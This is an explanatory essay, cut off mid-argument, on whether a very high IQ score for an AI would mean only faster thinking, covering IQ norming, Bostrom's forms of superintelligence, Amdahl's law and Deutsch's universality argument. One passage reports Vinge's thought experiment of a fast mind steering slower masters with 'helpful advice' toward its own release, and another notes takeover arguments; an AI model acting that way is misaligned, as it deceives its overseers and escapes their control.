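# Speed, IQ and superintelligence: whether a very high score means only faster thinking

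## What an IQ score is, and what a score of 333 would mean

An intelligence quotient, or IQ, is a score that compares a person's performance on a set of mental tests with that of other people of the same age. Test publishers set the average at 100. About two thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. Psychologists devised the first such tests for schoolchildren at the start of the twentieth century and later made versions for adults.

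Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes use IQ scores to describe how capable a future machine might be. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches people across the range of cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest, a definition close to the one the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives in the essay *Superintelligence* (2009). Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes an earlier definition by the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Neither Bostrom's definition nor Good's mentions speed. In a debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, the psychologist Steven Pinker denied that there is any coherent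 concept of superintelligence. Aaronson thought there was, with qualifications, but admitted that he could not give necessary and sufficient conditions for it.

Some people think that the whole idea comes down to speed. On their view a machine with an IQ of 333 would think as humans do and would simply finish sooner. The exact number carries no weight, and 333 can stand for any score far above the human range. The claim needs three premises:

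1. A very high IQ score reports a large amount of one quantity.
2. That quantity is speed.
3. More of it gives a mind that does what humans do, only sooner.

Someone could accept that IQ measures a single thing but deny that the thing is speed, or grant that it is speed but doubt that an enormous increase would leave the kind of thinking unchanged. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to Bostrom's later book on the subject, describes a "speed superintelligence" as a mind that could do what a human does, but faster, and lists it as one form among several. The claim about IQ 333 treats it as the only form. Bostrom's essay calls processing speed the most obvious advantage of machines, since an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one, but adds that better architectures and learning algorithms may turn out to be more important.

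How psychologists construct an IQ score determines whether it measures an amount of anything.

### How psychologists build and norm a test

The French psychologist Alfred Binet and his colleague Théodore Simon published their intelligence test in 1905. Test-makers still follow its basic logic, which *Binet's Error* (Anderson, 2017) sets out. They first measure how hard each question, or item, is by counting how many people answer it correctly. An item is harder the fewer people get it right. Next they keep only the items for which people who answer correctly also tend to get the other items right. They can then measure a person by the number of items he or she answers correctly.

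Nobody can tell whether 37 right answers out of 60 is a good result without knowing how other people did. Test-makers therefore give the finished test to a large sample of people of each age, the norm group, and report every later result by comparison with it. This is called "norming" the test. *A Century of Ability Testing* (Thorndike, 1990) similarly describes tests as systematic ways of collecting samples of behaviour that one can compare with other samples.

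The comparison group also changes over time. Average performance on intelligence tests rose through the twentieth century by about three IQ points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Haier (2014) points out in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* that publishers have to renew their norms periodically, and the Flynn effect is one reason. Unlike height or weight, an IQ score would therefore fall at each renewal even if the person or machine performed exactly as before.

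### 333 as a ratio IQ

Binet expressed a child's result as a mental age, meaning the age at which that result would be average. An eight-year-old who does as well as the average ten-year-old has a mental age of ten. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing the mental age by the child's actual age, and American psychologists multiplied the result by 100:

ratio IQ = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

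By this formula, a six-year-old with a mental age of 20 has a score of 333, because 20 ÷ 6 × 100 = 333. Such a child would have gained about three and a third years of mental age for every year of life. That is a rate of development, which is different from speed of thinking. An ordinary twenty-year-old can answer questions that an ordinary six-year-old could not answer even with a whole afternoon, so the difference between them is not chiefly speed.

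Stern wrote in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* that each age brings new achievements, such as the understanding of abstract concepts, and that test scales rightly set different kinds of task at different ages. He also warned against treating years of mental age as equal units. The steps from six to seven and from ten to eleven are equal on the calendar, but Stern thought it meaningless to ask whether they are equal psychologically. He regarded the scale's straight line through them as a methodical device.

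A defender of the speed view can point out that children's reaction times shorten steadily as they grow, across many kinds of task. Anderson accepts this, but argues that processing speed limits the differences between people of the same age, while growth with age comes from executive functions, the processes that hold information in mind, switch between tasks and suppress a wrong first response. His position is contested, but it means that even a psychologist who ties differences in intelligence to speed does not think mental age measures speed. Anderson also cites older studies that matched children of different IQs for mental age and found that they still had different strengths and weaknesses. On that evidence, the six-year-old with a mental age of 20 would not have the mind of a twenty-year-old.

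The figure of 20 is also a problem because, as Anderson notes, mental age stops rising somewhere between 14 and 18, so people aged 20 perform on average about as well as people a few years younger. If it stops at 16, then 16 is the highest mental age the norms can assign, and only a child of about four years and ten months could score 333. The formula works even less well for adults. An ordinary thirty-year-old would score 16 ÷ 30 × 100, or 53, and a thirty-year-old with an IQ of 333 would need a mental age of 100, for which the norms list no matching performance. The formula also gives absurd results for software. A program completed six months ago that matched the average adult would have a ratio IQ of 3,200, which would fall to 1,600 six months later with no change in its performance.

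Ratio IQ is still sometimes used. *Agreement between clinicians' and care givers' assessment of intelligence in Nigerian children* presents it as a workable substitute for children with intellectual disability where no locally standardised modern test exists. Psychologists needed a different score for adults, and so for any comparison between adults and machines.

### 333 as a deviation IQ

The American psychologist David Wechsler, whose adult test appeared in 1939, dropped the division by age. The modern score states how far a person's result lies from the average of the norm group, in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how widely results spread around their average. Most tests count one standard deviation as 15 points:

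deviation IQ = 100 + 15 × (number of standard deviations above the average)

Test-makers also adjust the results to fit a normal distribution, or bell curve. Each score then corresponds to a rank in the population, which makes it easy to calculate the share of people who would reach it.

| Deviation IQ | Standard deviations above average | Share of people at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
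| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 740 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 175 | 5 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 190 | 6 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 200 | 6.7 | 1 in 76 billion |
| 333 | 15.5 | 1 in 10⁵⁴ |

A score of 333 is (333 − 100) ÷ 15, or about 15.5, standard deviations above the mean. If the bell curve held exactly, one person in 10⁵⁴ would score that high. The Population Reference Bureau (PRB) estimates in *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* that about 117 billion humans have ever been born. If all of them had taken a modern test, the same curve predicts that one or two would have reached 200 and that the top score would be close to that figure. Finding one person at 333 would take about 10⁴³ times as many people as have ever been born.

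The population estimate is rough. PRB has no demographic data for more than 99 percent of the human past, fills the gap with assumed birth rates, and says its method may undercount. A *Scientific American* article with the same title says 117 billion is far too small. The uncertainty barely affects the result because the curve falls so steeply. Ten times as many people would raise the expected top score by only about five points.

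The meaning of a score of 333 depends on how many points the test counts as one standard deviation. Some tests have used 16 or 24 instead of 15. With 24, a score of 333 is 9.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 1 person in 7 × 10²¹ would reach it. That is still far more people than have ever lived, but the share is more than 10³² times larger than it is with 15.

These shares are calculated from a bell curve, which test-makers chose for its convenience in the middle of the range. Nobody has checked, or could check, that human ability follows the curve out to seven standard deviations, let alone fifteen, so the shares at the far end, including the figure of 1 in 10⁵⁴, don't describe real people.

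### Why no test could be normed that high

A norm group has to contain people who obtain the scores in question. When Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised Binet's scale for American use in 1916, he and his colleagues drew on about 2,300 people. A random sample of that size would contain, on average, about one person above 150 on the modern scale. Scores much higher than that rest on extrapolation. Haier notes that the margin of error is also often larger for high scores.

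The method for choosing questions also fails at scores this high. Test-makers judge one question to be harder than another if fewer people answer it correctly. No one would ever have correctly answered a question hard enough to separate a score of 333 from a score of 300, so test-makers could not rank such questions by difficulty. They also could not check whether people who answer them correctly tend to do well on the rest of the test.

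On a hypothetical test of 60 items, adults average 30 right answers, with a standard deviation of 8. A machine that gets every item right scores 3.75 standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 156. It could not demonstrate an IQ of 333 on this test, because the same formula would require 154 right answers.

People can write harder items and rank machines by how many each one solves. Such a ranking may be useful, but it would not be an IQ score, because an IQ score only shows where a test-taker stands relative to people of the same age.

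### Why 200 is not twice 100

An IQ score ranks a person against other people and doesn't measure an amount of something, as inches or grams do. Haier calls confusing the two the basic misunderstanding about intelligence tests. Inches form a ratio scale, on which zero means no length and 100 inches is twice 50. IQ has no such zero. In Haier's example, an IQ of 130 means only that a person ranks in the top 2 percent, not that they are 30 percent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100.

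An IQ of 200 is double an IQ of 100 only because of the convention used for the scale. If Wechsler and his successors had set the average at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, an IQ of 100 would have become 500 and an IQ of 200 would have become 1,167. The two people would have kept the same ranks, but the higher score would not have been double the lower one. With an average of zero, calling one score twice the other would have made no sense. A doubling of length, by contrast, is still a doubling whether it is measured in inches or centimetres.

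Equal gaps between IQ scores may not represent equal differences in intelligence either. A person who goes from 100 to 103 overtakes about 8 percent of the population, while a person who goes from 133 to 136 overtakes about half of 1 percent. Haier denies that these two gains are the same, though he still classes IQ scores as an interval scale, on which equal gaps should stand for equal differences. *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, a critique of one method for identifying learning disabilities, classes them as an ordinal scale at best. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like places in a race, where the runner-up may finish a second or an hour behind the winner. The ordinal classification fits better with the way test-makers produce the scores. On either view, a score of 333 would not mean three and a third times the intelligence of an average person.

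The psychologist Arthur Jensen wanted a scale with a true zero, and argued that researchers should replace test scores with response times on simple standard tasks. Milliseconds form a ratio scale, so "twice as fast" has a definite meaning. Haier, who reports the proposal with sympathy, wrote in 2014 that no ratio scale of intelligence yet existed. If Jensen's programme had succeeded, a score on his scale would have been an amount of speed, which is a different measurement from IQ.

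### Whether the score reflects one quantity

A ranking can still track a single underlying thing, as places in a race track running ability. The reason to think IQ does so is that scores on tests of quite different abilities all correlate positively. This pattern, called the positive manifold, is one of the best-replicated findings in psychology. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* gives the example that people who score above average on verbal reasoning also tend to score above average on numerical reasoning. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman summarised the pattern with a single number for each person, which he called *g*, for general factor. The technique, factor analysis, takes a table of the correlations between tests and finds one common factor that accounts for as much of the pattern as possible.

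An IQ score is only an estimate of *g*, and Haier adds that some tests reflect *g* more strongly than others. The standard description of human abilities, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model, puts *g* at the top, about ten broad abilities below it, and many narrow skills at the bottom. Processing speed, or how quickly a person completes simple mental tasks, is one of the broad abilities. The 2014 edition of Wechsler's test for children also reports it as one of five main components, along with verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning and working memory. Speed might still underlie all the other abilities, and psychologists have looked for evidence of that in the correlations between speed and IQ.

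Psychologists agree on the pattern far more than on its cause. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g and Correlations* describes a lively debate over what *g* is. Spearman suggested mental energy, and later researchers proposed mental speed, among other candidates. Others deny that *g* has a single cause. *The Relationship between Theory of Mind and Intelligence* describes one such view, which it calls formative, in which the general factor is a mathematical consequence of many processes working together.

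Suppose, for example, that the mind has three separate processes, and that people's strengths in them are unrelated. One test uses the first and second processes, another uses the second and third, and the last uses the first and third. Each pair of tests shares one process, so all the scores correlate positively, and factor analysis will extract a general factor. Yet no process is used in all three tests, and nothing in anyone's head corresponds to the factor. The process overlap theory of Kovacs and Conway is similar, but adds that tests draw on some general-purpose processes much more often than on specialised ones. *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* prefers this theory because it explains the correlations without needing *g* as a cause.

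The dispute remains open, though Anderson reports that most specialists in mental testing now accept *g* as real. But the first premise of the speed argument requires a single quantity that a mind could have vastly more of, not just a useful summary. The positive manifold alone cannot establish that such a quantity exists, because it describes how differences between people are correlated. In the example of the three processes, there is no single thing to increase, and a machine might have ten times as much of one process and none of another.

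### What the holder of the score could do

Within the human range, an IQ score has practical meaning because there are records of what people with various scores have gone on to do. Stern still advised caution. He thought the score was most useful for negative predictions, such as which schools or professions would be too demanding for someone, and much less useful for predicting what a person would achieve, because that also depends on interests, special talents and strength of will.

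There are no records of what someone with an IQ above the human range can do. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observed that people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and in a wide range of demanding jobs. But if a future AI were shown to have an IQ of 6,455, he argued, we would have no idea what it could do. We would not even know that it had as much general intelligence as a normal adult, because it might consist of special-purpose algorithms that solve typical test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else. His warning also applies to the IQ scores that people now publish for existing AI models.

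Bostrom still thought superintelligence was a meaningful idea, and suggested that the gap between such a machine and us might be like the gap between an average human and a beetle or a worm, much wider than that between a scientific genius and an average person. This is an analogy, and no measurement supports it, just as none supports a score of 333. For his own analysis, he replaced the single score with a list of tasks that would matter in practice, including planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research, and asked whether each imagined system had the skills to succeed at them.

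## What speed alone would give a mind, and what it would not

According to the claim about an IQ of 333, the machine would get where a person gets, only sooner. But a mind can finish sooner for several reasons, and people use the word "fast" for at least four different things:

- Running speed is how many steps of a fixed thinking process a mind carries out per second.
- Time to solution is how long a mind takes to solve a given problem.
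- Parallel working means that many copies of a mind divide up a task.
- The rate of learning is how much a mind learns from each example.

How long a mind takes to solve a problem depends on its method as well as its speed. Adding up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 at one addition per second takes eleven and a half days. Someone who knows that the numbers from 1 to n add up to n × (n + 1) ÷ 2 can do it on paper in about a minute. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster but still added the numbers one by one would need 100 seconds, so it would finish after the person with the formula.

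For some problems, even an enormous gain in running speed helps very little. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a forum post by a pseudonymous AI researcher, gives the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. There are about 44 billion routes through 15 cities and about 178 trillion through 18. Someone who tried every route at 10,000 times the speed could handle 18 cities in the time that 15 used to take, but not 19. The researcher adds that a couple of hundred cities would take more work than fits into the lifespan of the universe. That is true of trying every route, but mathematicians with better methods have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities.

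Ten thousand copies of a mind carry out as many steps per second as one copy running 10,000 times faster, but they can't always get as much done. The copies could mark 10,000 exam papers in the time one person takes to mark one. They would help much less with a proof in which each step depends on the one before. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching together would be only a bit quicker than one. Groups also lose time to communication. Their main advantage is that their members know different things and try different approaches, although a single fast mind could try several approaches one after another.

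Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, distinguishes learning in less time from learning from less data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had trained for perhaps a year, whereas Lee had been a professional since 1995. But AlphaGo went through far more games in that year than a person could in a lifetime, so it did not necessarily learn more from each game.

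A faster mind gets through a set of examples sooner, but its speed adds no information to them. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of a man who says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intellect could work out the sex of the third from that, however long it thought.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Speed superintelligence, the faster but otherwise human-like mind mentioned earlier, is one of three forms in Bostrom's 2014 book. The other two are:

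- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains.
- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent.

*Superintelligence 5* compares the three forms of superintelligence to ways of becoming a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. Pablo and Leo's short encyclopedia entry, *Quality superintelligence*, uses the words "at least as fast", so a quality superintelligence need not run any faster than a person. Bostrom's examples of differences in quality are the differences between humans and other animals, and between people with and without a particular mental capacity.

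Bostrom also thought that any of the three forms could eventually develop the technology to create the other two. In his terms, they therefore have the same indirect reach, meaning the problems a form can solve by first building something better. They differ in direct reach, which covers the problems a form can solve as it stands.

The computer scientist Yorick Wilks questioned this in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019), asking why greater speed should lead to better quality if the two are independent. He argued that faster processors had not by themselves improved AI, and credited better theories and algorithms along with larger memory and processors. But in Bostrom's argument, a fast mind with a human researcher's abilities could do the research that leads to a better kind of mind, if human researchers could do it at all. Quality would still be separate from speed, because the fast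 mind would have to invent the better one.

Wilks also pointed out that very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent. This shows that speed without general ability is not enough for intelligence, but it doesn't show what would happen if a mind with human abilities ran much faster.

### A mind at 10,000 times human speed

Bostrom's simplest example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as the brain does. If it ran 10,000 times faster than the original, it would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes, and a one-second wait for the outside world would feel like 2.8 hours.

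| Event in the outside world | How long it takes | How long it feels to the fast mind |
|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 seconds | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| A signal travels round the Earth at the speed of light | 0.13 seconds | 22 minutes |
| A committee meets | 1 hour | 14 months |
| The committee's members sleep | 8 hours | 9 years |
| A drug trial runs its course | 5 years | 50,000 years |

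*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom's description of such a mind watching a friend drop a teacup. To the mind, the fall lasts several hours, enough time to order a new cup, read some papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little too long, but the description is otherwise right. Bostrom also reckons that the mind could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. That is plausible if the thesis needs nothing from outside the mind, since four hours would give it more than four and a half years of uninterrupted thought.

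Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, derive the figure of 10,000 in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a computer needed 1,000 switching operations, one after another, to do the work of one firing, it could still work 10,000 times as fast as a neuron (a billion ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100).

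Yudkowsky and Soares present this as a point about what physics permits. They don't claim to know how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take, and they say researchers haven't agreed on what computation determines whether a neuron fires. The estimate concerns only running speed, so it gives no reason to think anyone knows how to make transistors do what neurons do.

### The case that speed alone is formidable

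A human mind that ran this fast would have a large advantage in any contest that depends on planning. It could spend more than a year on its next move while its opponents held a one-hour meeting, and nine more years while they slept. It would never have to rush, and could think carefully even about repartee, timed mental arithmetic and emergency decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares add that machines would not need to sleep or eat, and could copy themselves and exchange experiences. They argue that being far superior on only one or two dimensions might give a decisive advantage, and compare this to the Spanish conquest of the Americas, where both sides had much the same brains. The comparison supports the idea that equal minds can end up with very unequal power. It is weaker evidence about speed, since the Spanish did not think faster, and historians attribute much of the outcome to epidemics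 and local allies.

Sotala offers better evidence that more time for thought improves the result. He describes a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, the "superforecasters", predicted political events more accurately than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Their predictions 300 days ahead were more accurate than the other contestants' predictions 100 days ahead. They broke a question into parts, looked up what they didn't know and considered many ways an event could happen. This work is slow and effortful, but a faster mind could do it for every question it faced. However, the superforecasters also chose better questions to ask themselves than other people did, and the tournament cannot show how well the others would have done with 10,000 times as long.

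In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited access to data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for them is 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, within some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would find "helpful advice" to give the masters that would incidentally lead to freedom. Apart from speed, the prisoner needs only the abilities of an ordinary person. The example assumes that the masters read the advice and act on it. They would do so at their own pace, so the prisoner would have to wait a very long time for every reply.

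### Vinge's dog

Vinge used the name "weak superhumanity" for a human-equivalent mind running at high speed, such as this prisoner, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He did not think the weak kind was the most important. He admitted that he could not say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, but he thought the difference was profound. To illustrate it, he asked whether running a dog's mind at very high speed, for the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight.

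At 10,000 times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in about five weeks. Nobody has run the experiment, so the example relies on the reader's judgement that the dog would know a great deal about smells and nothing about geometry. That judgement seems safe, because dogs have lived alongside people for thousands of years and none has learned even the beginnings of arithmetic from us. If the judgement is right, at least one kind of mind lacks something that no amount of extra time would supply, so not every difference in intelligence is a difference in speed.

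The dog example does not show that human minds are limited in the same way. A defender of the speed view can reply that human minds, unlike dogs' minds, are already general. People can invent notations, write down what they can't hold in their heads, correct their own methods and teach one another concepts that nobody had a century earlier. The physicist David Deutsch argues on such grounds that a human mind can in principle understand anything that can be explained. If a mind must pass some threshold to do this, we are above it and dogs are below it, so a dog's limits are not evidence of ours.

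Much then depends on whether there is such a threshold and whether crossing it is enough. The reply shows at most what people could do with unlimited time and paper, not that two general minds with the same number of steps would get equally far. Sotala gives a reason to doubt that they would, citing the psychologist Gary Klein's finding that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causal factors and six steps. Someone who could hold thirty factors in mind might immediately see a connection that a faster person, working through them three at a time, would take very long to find or never think to look for. A defender can correctly answer that notes and computer models already extend human memory, but somebody still has to decide what to put into the model.

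The dog example also leaves out culture. A human who grew up alone and lived for a thousand years might not discover much geometry either, since people needed many generations of exchanging ideas to work out what a schoolchild now learns. Some of the gap between dog and human insight may therefore come from knowledge we inherit from others, though dogs, unlike children, can't learn it.

In an aside, Vinge supposes that somebody cleverly rewires the dog's mind before running it at high speed, and says we "might see something different". The rewiring would make the speed more useful, because a better method gains more from extra time than a poor one. Vinge describes the origin of human thought in a similar way. Animals adapt to most problems no faster than natural selection works, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. That gain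 came from a new method and didn't require nerve cells to fire thousands of times faster.

Vinge also argued that a mind whose capacity stays the same cannot go on for ever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through those years in about a day. Vinge expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. No one has lived long enough to test this, and a designer could perhaps avoid it by restarting the mind from an earlier copy or by adding memory, though adding memory would change more than the mind's speed.

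### A speed explosion from inside and outside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of intelligence, considers a society of minds that live inside a computer simulation. In his analysis, whether anyone would notice a huge increase in running speed depends on whether they are inside or outside the simulation. He argues that a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computational resources, can happen without an "intelligence explosion", a rapid increase in intelligence far beyond the human level.

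Hutter quotes an argument by Yudkowsky for expecting a speed explosion. Suppose human-level AIs take over the research that makes computers faster, and this research doubles computing speed for every two years of work. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process before it reaches infinity, but thinks it could go very far first.

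If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their simulated world equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because everything around them speeds up at the same rate as their thoughts. They could detect the change only by observing the real world, where everything would appear to slow down. The people there would seem slower to them but, in Hutter's view, no dumber.

Outside observers, by contrast, could at first record what the simulated society does and play it back in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until they could measure only coarse statistical properties. Hutter adds that a society under pressure to save memory would compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise. The observers might then be unable to tell an intelligence explosion from a very fast computer producing nothing of interest.

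This case comes close to the claim about IQ 333, since the minds think exactly as before, only faster. The insiders are no more intelligent by their own standards, but they could still be formidable compared with outsiders, because they would do a thousand years of research in an afternoon of outside time.

If the minds speed up but their surroundings do not, each mind has more time to think about each thing it observes, and Hutter expects it to make better decisions. But it receives less new information for each hour of its own thought, and there may be a limit to what it can do with that information. If the surroundings speed up instead, the mind receives more information before each decision and has less time to reflect on it. Adding more minds at the same speed does not make any one of them more intelligent, though the society may produce inventions faster.

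Hutter does not rule out a link between speed and intelligence. Many AI programs give better answers when they have more computing time. Some of these, mostly in well-defined search and planning problems, would reach the best possible answer with unlimited time, while others level off below it. He also asks whether, of two programs that always give the same answers, the faster one is more intelligent, and finds it hard to draw a clear boundary. In noughts and crosses, extra speed cannot improve the play of someone who never loses and takes every chance to win, so two such players can differ only in how quickly they move. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near a limit of this kind in the real world. He also notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

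### Waiting for the world

Most projects involve some waiting. A biologist waits for cells to grow, an engineer for a part to arrive, and a programmer for tests to run. Faster thought does not shorten these waits. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the corresponding point about computers in 1967, and the formula named after him applies to any project:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

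Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. As s grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1 ÷ w. If 10 percent of a project's time is spent waiting on experiments, faster thinking can make the whole project at most ten times faster.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster | Upper limit |
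|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.99 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 909 | 1,000 |

A ten-year project that includes one year of waiting would take a mind at 10,000 times human speed one year and eight hours. Nearly all the benefit comes from the first few multiples of speed, and going from 10,000 to 1,000,000 would save less than eight more hours. Software developers already face this limit when a program writes code faster than people can review it.

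Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, made a broader version of this objection in his 2008 essay *Thinkism*, his word for the belief that more intelligence alone would solve problems such as ageing and cancer. Kelly argued that no intelligence could work out how the human body ages just by reading the existing literature and thinking about it. Somebody has to run experiments, many of which take years because cells and bodies take years to change. Computer simulations can help, but researchers still have to check them against the real world, which takes time.

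Sotala replies to a similar objection by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Sotala grants that a learner needs feedback, but argues that it can often get it from existing records. Chess players improve mainly by studying published games, predicting each move and checking it against the grandmaster's. They spend less time playing live opponents. An AI could learn about social behaviour the same way, by testing its predictions against the vast number of conversations and videos online. Mathematics and software security need even less outside input. Sotala accepts that physics would probably require new experiments.

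His reply works well in fields where the answers are already on record or a computer can check them. AlphaGo could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are completely known, so every simulated game was a real game. Nobody knows the rules of a living cell that well, so Kelly's objection still mostly holds in biology and medicine, the fields he chose.

A defender can also point out that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed project, whereas a good thinker would redesign it. Suppose that one of 1,000 bottles contains a contaminant, each test takes a day, and the laboratory can run only one test at a time. Testing the bottles one by one could take 999 days. But a researcher who mixes samples from half the bottles, tests the mixture and then repeats this with whichever half contains the contaminant needs only ten days. Waiting still takes up almost the same share of the project,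 but the total wait is about a hundredth as long. A fast mind would have years of its own time between tests to think of this method. A mind that was no faster than ours but better at designing experiments would save just as many days. The better method saves the time in both cases, and speed helps only to the extent that the extra thinking time leads the mind to find it.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

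Yudkowsky's series of ever shorter doublings becomes relevant again if fast minds work on AI research. If they can build still faster or better minds, the limits of the first generation may not matter for long. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the growth rates this requires. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) criticises the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad thinks that claims of this size require very strong evidence, and that their defenders have not supplied it.

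Thorstad expects several things to slow the growth. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. Between 1971 and 2014, chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors per chip about every two years, but only by using more labour and money as research productivity fell eighteen-fold. Physical limits on energy and transistor size add to the difficulty. He also expects bottlenecks of the kind Amdahl's formula describes, an argument he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

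A defender can answer that fast minds add labour. A research team working at 10,000 times human speed could far more than offset an eighteen-fold fall in productivity, as long as thinking was the scarce input. Thorstad would reply that ideas become harder to find because of the problem itself, whoever is working on it, and that chip-making also needs factories, materials and energy. His reply is strong against the claim that growth will continue through many generations, but much weaker against the claim that there will be a single large step. He allows that falling productivity may not seriously hinder research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge.

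Thorstad's remaining argument bears directly on whether intelligence is speed. He reports that exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. The best circuits had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972. If intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible.

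Whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, where every 400 points multiply the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Both descriptions are equally correct, but neither means that the program is a particular number of times more intelligent, for the same reason that an IQ of 200 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 100.

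Sotala gives a different reason to doubt that returns to intelligence diminish steadily. The size of the birth canal, the brain's demand for energy and the slowness of nerve signals all limit human intelligence, but these limits are unrelated to how useful further intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if returns began to fall sharply just where those limits happened to stop us. He also cites Yudkowsky's observation that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so large gains in ability have not always needed exponentially more hardware. The comparison counts against Thorstad's pattern as a general rule, and also against the speed view, because faster neurons don't explain why people can do mathematics that chimpanzees can't.

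Thorstad thinks it should be uncontroversial that the singularity hypothesis is false, but AI researchers are divided. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) includes a question about the argument that if AI systems did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that this argument is broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent, and the answer has hardly changed since 2016.

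## The argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computing, makes the most careful case that no machine could be more than a faster human. He argues from the theory of computation, rather than from IQ scores, that people can already, in principle, understand anything that has an explanation. He calls such a mind a "universal explainer". If he is right, we could understand any idea that a machine with an IQ of 333 could, and the machine would at most get to it sooner.

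Deutsch set out the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He went through it again when Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *David Deutsch*, asked him why he expects AIs to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a universal computer. With the right program, it can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
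2. As hardware, universal computers differ only in speed and memory.
3. People can add to their own speed and memory until they match any other being.
4. Whatever has an explanation, a person with enough speed and memory can understand.
5. Therefore an AGI would have the same range as a human.

The first premise goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an idealised machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a short list of rules. One version, the universal machine, can imitate all the others when given the right program. Deutsch adds that no physical object can compute anything that a universal computer cannot. Given enough time, then, such a computer could imitate an AGI or an alien's brain.

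For the next two premises, he argues that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He makes a similar argument about specialised hardware. Suppose that one part of the brain produces mathematical insight and somebody is born without that part. It normally exchanges electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that worked out the same signals could replace it.

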